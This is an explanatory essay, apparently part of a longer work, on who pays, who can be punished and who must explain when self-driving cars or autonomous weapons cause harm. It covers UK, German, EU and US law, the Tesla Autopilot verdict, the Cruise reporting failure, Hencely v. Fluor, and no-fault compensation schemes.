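The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives every authorised car an "authorised self-driving entity", which will usually be the manufacturer or the developer. This company must make sure the car can drive itself safely and legally for as long as it is authorised. If the car breaks a traffic rule, the government can order the company to pay a penalty, compensate the people affected or prevent similar offences, which may well require changing the car's software.

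Under UK law, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" when the self-driving feature is on. Parliament gave this person immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives, so someone who reads a book while the car runs a red light commits no offence. The immunity ends if the car asks the person to take over and the notice period it gives runs out. It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, and people lose it if they tamper with the car to make the feature work where it isn't authorised. To claim the immunity, they have to prove that the feature was on and that the notice period had not expired, and they will probably need the car's records to do so, which the company may hold.

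The act's heaviest penalties for companies and their managers are for giving the government false safety information or withholding information the company must provide. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the information would have revealed a greater risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. A company can't go to prison, but the basic offence also applies to any senior manager who consented and to the person the company nominated as responsible for the information, unless that person took all reasonable precautions. An engineer who writes a dangerous braking rule but reports the test results honestly does not commit this offence, though gross carelessness that kills someone can still be manslaughter.

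The act also extends an older offence, fitting dangerous parts to a vehicle, to cover software. The car owner Doctorow describes could therefore break the law by installing a program that makes the car unsafe, even if the car has no digital lock.

Insurers will meet claims from other road users under a 2018 statute, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS. A pedestrian injured by a self-driving car can claim from the car's insurer without proving that the code was defective, and the insurer can then claim against the manufacturer or anyone else who is liable. The insurer, which has no control over the software, therefore pays first, and the developer pays only if the insurer can prove its own claim. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists insurers' access to vehicle data among the main questions the government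 still has to settle.

Few of these rules affect British drivers yet. The part of the act on permits for driverless passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). London's first robotaxi service, which Wayve runs with Uber, did not use one of these permits. Its cars have ordinary private-hire licences, which legally require a human driver, according to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). The government can't authorise any self-driving car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. Consultation on a draft closed on 9 September, and CMS, in *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), expects the full system in the second half of 2027.

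### Germany and the European Union

German law places liability first on the keeper, the person or company that runs the car at its own expense. Under the Road Traffic Act, the keeper must pay for injuries the car causes, whether a person or software was driving, unless something like a natural disaster was responsible. The keeper is still liable if a faulty update caused the crash. The act caps this strict liability at €5 million per event for deaths and injuries, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused the harm. Compulsory insurance covers most of the cost.

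If the keeper is a robotaxi company that writes its own software, the party that controls the code pays. When a family keeps the car, their insurer pays for damage caused by software that neither can read, and has to pursue the manufacturer to recover the money. German law makes such claims somewhat easier. The keeper of a car with an autonomous driving function must store data about crashes and near misses, and an injured person can request the data they need to pursue a claim.

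The manufacturer's own liability is about to change across the European Union. Directive 2024/2853, the new product liability directive, is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes three changes that matter for robotic cars:

- Software counts as a product, so the developer of a driving program can be liable alongside the carmaker.
- A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect lies in an update under its control, or in its failure to supply an update that the product needed to stay safe.
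- A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

The second change ties liability to the power to update the software. A carmaker that can still update a car in its eighth year can't treat the car as finished when it left the factory.

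The directive leaves manufacturers some protection. Courts may order only necessary and proportionate disclosure and must consider trade secrets. A manufacturer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has removed this defence. The developer of a neural network that failed in an unfamiliar scene might make this argument, but a claimant could answer that more testing would have exposed the failure.

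Cars already on the market stay under the 1985 rules. It is less clear what a court should do about a car sold in 2025 that receives a bad update in 2027. The victim might argue that the update is itself a new product. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025.

### California and Congress

Since July 2026, police in California who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance. The company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The Department of Motor Vehicles then investigates, and it can restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company doesn't correct the problem (The Washington Times, 2026). The notice carries no fine, according to the motoring site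 Wheelfront. A fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly matter to a company with hundreds of cars, whereas losing the permit would end its business in the state. But the department is unlikely to revoke a permit over one illegal turn, so minor offences may cost the company nothing.

The notice at least reaches the party that can change the code, but it doesn't help people the car has injured. They have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

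No US federal law settles who is liable when a robotic car crashes. The BUILD America 250 Act, a transport bill that a House committee approved by 62 votes to 2 in May, would give the manufacturer of a driverless truck the duties of a human driver. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, the bill expressly leaves the law on fault, defects and causation unchanged, so juries would still decide who pays. The bill was still in dispute on 18 November, when Wilson (2026) reported on the campaign against it in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*.

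Another bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would create a national crash database. As introduced in February, it would also stop states from requiring companies to send them the same data directly, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026). Companies would have somewhat less paperwork, but states would depend on what the companies chose to report to the federal government.

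### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on driving software concerns Autopilot, a Level 2 system, meaning the driver is supposed to watch the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

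McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed, and Tesla blamed him alone. The plaintiffs argued that the name "Autopilot" had misled him and that Tesla let drivers use the feature on roads it was not designed for. McGee and Tesla each had some control, since he could have braked and only Tesla could have stopped Autopilot from working on that road.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla owes its share of their losses, plus punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. The table uses the awards reported in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

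| Award | Total loss | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | about $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | about $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | – | $200 million |
| Total | about $129 million | about $243 million |

The plaintiffs nearly had to argue their case without the best evidence. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent Tesla video and sensor data within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs it could not find the data. They hired a hacker, who recovered it from the car's computer, and Tesla then found the copy on its servers. The company denied hiding it deliberately. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the software had detected danger ahead but had not warned McGee. As in the Volkswagen case, important evidence came from someone who could get past a carmaker's protections.

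In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The attorneys general of those three states sided with Tesla in July. They want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would cut the punitive award to about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation. The appeal was still pending on 9 November, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla was again blaming the driver's recklessness.

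An association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that punitive damages encourage companies to make safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026). Its members earn their living from such awards, but the missing file partly supports their argument. If only one victim in five can get the records needed to prove a claim, a company that pays ordinary compensation will expect to pay for only a fifth of the harm it causes. Damages of five times the loss would restore its incentive to prevent that harm. But nobody knows the real proportion, so juries can't calculate punitive damages precisely this way.

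American courts can also penalise a company for withholding evidence, and can even decide the case against it. According to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*, the family of a 19-year-old who died in another Florida crash has asked for such a ruling, claiming that Tesla repeatedly refused to hand over records of impact tests. The European presumption of a defect would have a similar effect, but a claimant would need to show a plausible case rather than spend years arguing over a company's conduct.

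### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company's staff met regulators the next day, according to an investigation Cruise later commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The staff did not mention the dragging. They played a video of the crash and expected regulators to see it there, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video at some meetings. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left the dragging out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

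Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, but did not find that the staff had set out to deceive anyone. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a criminal fine of $500,000, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $112,500 to the California commission that regulates robotaxi services. These payments totaled about $2.1 million, much less than the $8 million to $12 million Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman. The department's suspension of its permits hurt Cruise far more, because it stopped the company's driverless service in California. General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024.

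Tesla and Cruise each held the best record of its car's crash, and outsiders had to find out for themselves what that record contained. The NTSB obtained the car's data after the Tempe crash, but most crashes get no such investigation. A simple safeguard would be for each car to send its crash file to an independent body and the company at the same time. This would raise questions about passengers' privacy, but would make it much harder for a company to lose or misdescribe the evidence.

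### A robotaxi hits a pedestrian after an update

A hypothetical case shows how these rules work together. A company that develops, owns and operates its robotaxis sends out an update that makes them less hesitant at crossings. Its simulations had shown that the update would cause more near misses, but the company left this out of a required safety report. Two days later, one of the cars seriously injures a pedestrian who has the right of way.

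| Place | Who pays her | Who can be punished | Who can be made to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, once the 2024 act is fully in force | The insurer, which can claim the money back from the company | The company, for the traffic offence and the omission; for the omission, also the nominated person and any manager who agreed to it | The company and its staff, by order of the government or its crash inspectors |
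| Germany | The company as keeper, through its insurer | Individual employees for negligent injury; authorities can also fine the company | The company, which must store the crash data and share what her claim requires |
| California | The company, if she proves negligence or a defect, or if it settles | The company, which may lose its permit and face prosecution for a false report | The company, in reply to a police notice or to her lawyers before a trial |

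The company that controls the software ends up paying in Germany and California, and also in Britain if the insurer pursues its claim. The main difference is what the pedestrian has to prove. In Germany and Britain, she needs to show that the car caused her injury. In California, she may also have to show what was wrong with the update, which takes the simulation results and an expert who can interpret them. A lawyer may take her case if she will never walk again, but is unlikely to take it for a broken wrist, because the expert could cost more than the claim is worth.

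A settlement would spare the victim a trial, and companies have good reason to offer one. But settlements are often confidential, so the next victim of the same software update may have to build a case from the beginning.

The engineers are unlikely to be punished anywhere unless prosecutors can show that a particular person was seriously careless or helped mislead the regulator. That is probably right for an engineer who reported the near misses to a manager. The British act at least gives the company's nominated person a strong personal reason to ask what the simulations showed.

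### States, commanders and the review of new weapons

Under international law, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and must make full reparation if they break that law. The state that chose to buy and use a weapon's software is therefore liable for unlawful strikes, even if a contractor wrote the software. But a strike that kills civilians isn't always unlawful. If the attackers took every feasible precaution but killed a farmer because they reasonably mistook his truck for a military one, the state may not owe his family any compensation.

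Even when a strike was unlawful, the victim's family can seldom enforce the state's duty to pay compensation. The claim normally belongs to the family's own government, which may give it up in a peace settlement. Courts in other countries usually cannot hear a case against a foreign state over its military operations, and the state's own courts may reject it. In 2009, a German colonel in Kunduz, Afghanistan, called in an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers, which killed many civilians. Germany voluntarily paid affected families $5,000 each. In 2016, Germany's highest civil court held that the law on compensation for officials' misconduct does not cover military operations abroad, so the families could not claim damages from the German state. By contrast, a pedestrian hit by a robotic car in Berlin can claim from the car's keeper without proving that anyone was at fault.

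Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one, so prosecutors would have to charge the commander directly. They would usually have to prove an intention to attack civilians, though some courts have accepted recklessness. Commanders who ordered attacks on every vehicle flagged by the lenient recognition program might be convicted on that basis if they knew that about half were civilian, but probably not if the developer had told them only that the program was "98 per cent accurate".

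Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine, before they use a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. These reviews happen while the army can still reject the software or ask for changes. However, each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, and many states have no regular procedure.

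Software updates also make it hard to tell when a weapon counts as new. Military lawyers might approve a drone that recognises tanks, and the developer might then add pickup trucks in the next update. The Red Cross advises states to repeat the review when a modification alters a weapon's function, which this one clearly does. Retraining that causes slightly more frequent false alarms is a harder case, because the function stays the same while the risk to civilians increases. An army that received such updates every week would need a quick technical test to decide which ones its lawyers should see.

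### When can a victim sue the contractor?

American law gives the government immunity from claims over its combat activities in wartime, and has often protected its contractors too. The main precedent is *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a Marine pilot who drowned after his helicopter crashed. His father claimed that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required it to open outwards. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas restated the three conditions under which *Boyle* protects a manufacturer:

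1. The government approved precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about the dangers they involved.

Hencely, an American soldier, suffered brain injuries when a Taliban operative blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan in 2016. The attacker worked on the base under the contractor Fluor. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him properly and that he had built the bomb with Fluor's tools. Lower courts rejected Hencely's claim against Fluor because it arose from combat activities under military command. On 22 April 2026, the Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of. Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026) describes the ruling as replacing a blanket rule with an inquiry into the contractor's particular conduct.

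The case was about supervising workers, but its reasoning could matter for software. The court repeated an example from *Boyle*, in which the government orders an air conditioner with a certain cooling capacity but leaves the construction to the manufacturer. A manufacturer who builds it carelessly has no protection. An army might likewise order a program that finds 95 per cent of enemy vehicles and leave the training to the developer. If the developer carelessly trained it to recognise muddy tracks instead of vehicles, a court could let a victim's claim go ahead. If the army had approved the training pictures after a warning about the mud, the developer would probably be protected.

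Under this approach, a contractor's liability roughly matches its control, because it can be held liable for the choices it kept for itself. The third condition also rewards contractors for disclosing what they know. But the rule gives them a reason to have officials approve as many technical details as possible, including ones the officials don't understand. According to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), contractors will probably also reconsider their prices. If they raise them, the government would pay for part of the risk.

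A foreign civilian would find such a case harder to win than an American soldier would. The contractor might argue that the case belongs in another country's courts, and the government might refuse to release secret evidence. But in November 2024, an American jury awarded $42 million to three Iraqis who had accused the contractor CACI of taking part in their abuse at Abu Ghraib prison. They had sued in 2008, and CACI appealed the verdict.

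### A drone strikes a farmer's truck

Suppose an American unit installs the update that adds pickup trucks to the drone's list of targets, and nobody repeats the legal review. The drone then attacks a farmer's truck and kills him.

| Party | Does it have to pay? | Can it be punished? | Can the family make it explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | Yes, if the strike was unlawful, but the family can rarely enforce this | Other states can protest or impose sanctions | Rarely, because it can keep the records secret |
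| The commander | Almost never personally | Yes, for a deliberate or perhaps a reckless attack; the army can also discipline carelessness | No, but military investigators can |
| The developer | Perhaps, if the army neither ordered nor approved what went wrong | Seldom, though the army can end the contract | Only if a lawsuit gets far enough |

In practice, the family's best hope is a voluntary condolence payment, made without admission of liability. Congress has authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on such payments, but the Pentagon has used little of the money. Ukrainians can record their losses in an international register of damage that the Council of Europe set up in 2023, but registering does not by itself bring them any money.

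The outcome was much the same when a human crew picked the wrong vehicle. On 29 August 2021, an American drone crew followed a white Toyota around Kabul for hours, took its driver for an Islamic State attacker and fired, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver worked for an aid organisation. The Pentagon admitted the mistake after journalists investigated the strike, and offered condolence payments. Its inquiry blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no breach of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. If software had misidentified the driver, the military could have given the same explanation and also blamed the program, while the program's records would have stayed with the military or the developer.

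### Paying victims without proving fault

A no-fault scheme pays people for their injuries without asking whether anyone did wrong. New Zealand has had one for accidents since 1974, and in exchange its residents have largely given up the right to sue over injuries. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, two American law professors, proposed in 2019 that manufacturers of highly automated cars pay for all injuries arising from the cars' use, whether or not the car was defective. Under their proposal, the pedestrian in California would not need an expert or the simulation results to be compensated.

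The usual objection is that a company won't correct its mistakes if it isn't liable for them, but whether it does depends largely on who pays for the scheme. Suppose there are ten robotaxi companies of equal size, and one of them injures 20 people a year at an average cost of $500,000 each. A change to its code would cost $2 million a year and prevent eight of those injuries, or $4 million of harm.

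| Who pays for the injuries | What the company saves by changing the code | Is the $2 million change worth it to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays all its own victims | $4 million | Yes |
| All ten companies contribute equally to a fund | $400,000 | No |
| The company pays only the one victim in five who can prove fault | $800,000 | No |

A no-fault scheme that charges each company for its own crashes gives companies the best reason to fix their software, but that incentive weakens if an insurer charges them all the same premium. A fund that all companies pay into equally also weakens the incentive, and so does a fault-based system if most victims can't prove their claims.

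No-fault compensation may still leave facts hidden that a trial can reveal. It would have paid Benavides's family without anyone having to find the missing file. Britain's plan for crash inspectors is a partial solution. The inspectors can demand records and search premises to find out why a crash happened, but they have no role in deciding who was to blame. A country could combine these inspectors with no-fault payments, so that victims are paid quickly and the investigation continues without depending on their willingness to refuse a settlement.

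In a related proposal, *War Torts* (2016), by the law professor Rebecca Crootof, argues that states should pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when nobody committed a war crime. This would help families like the farmer's, who now depend on the goodwill of the army that killed him. It would probably affect the code less than a similar rule for cars. With the lenient recognition program, the army destroyed five extra military vehicles and about 18 extra civilian ones. If the army had to pay $1 million for each civilian vehicle, using that program would cost it about $18 million more, or about $3.6 million for each extra military vehicle destroyed. A government that feared losing a war might think that a good price, although paying would not make attacks on civilians lawful.
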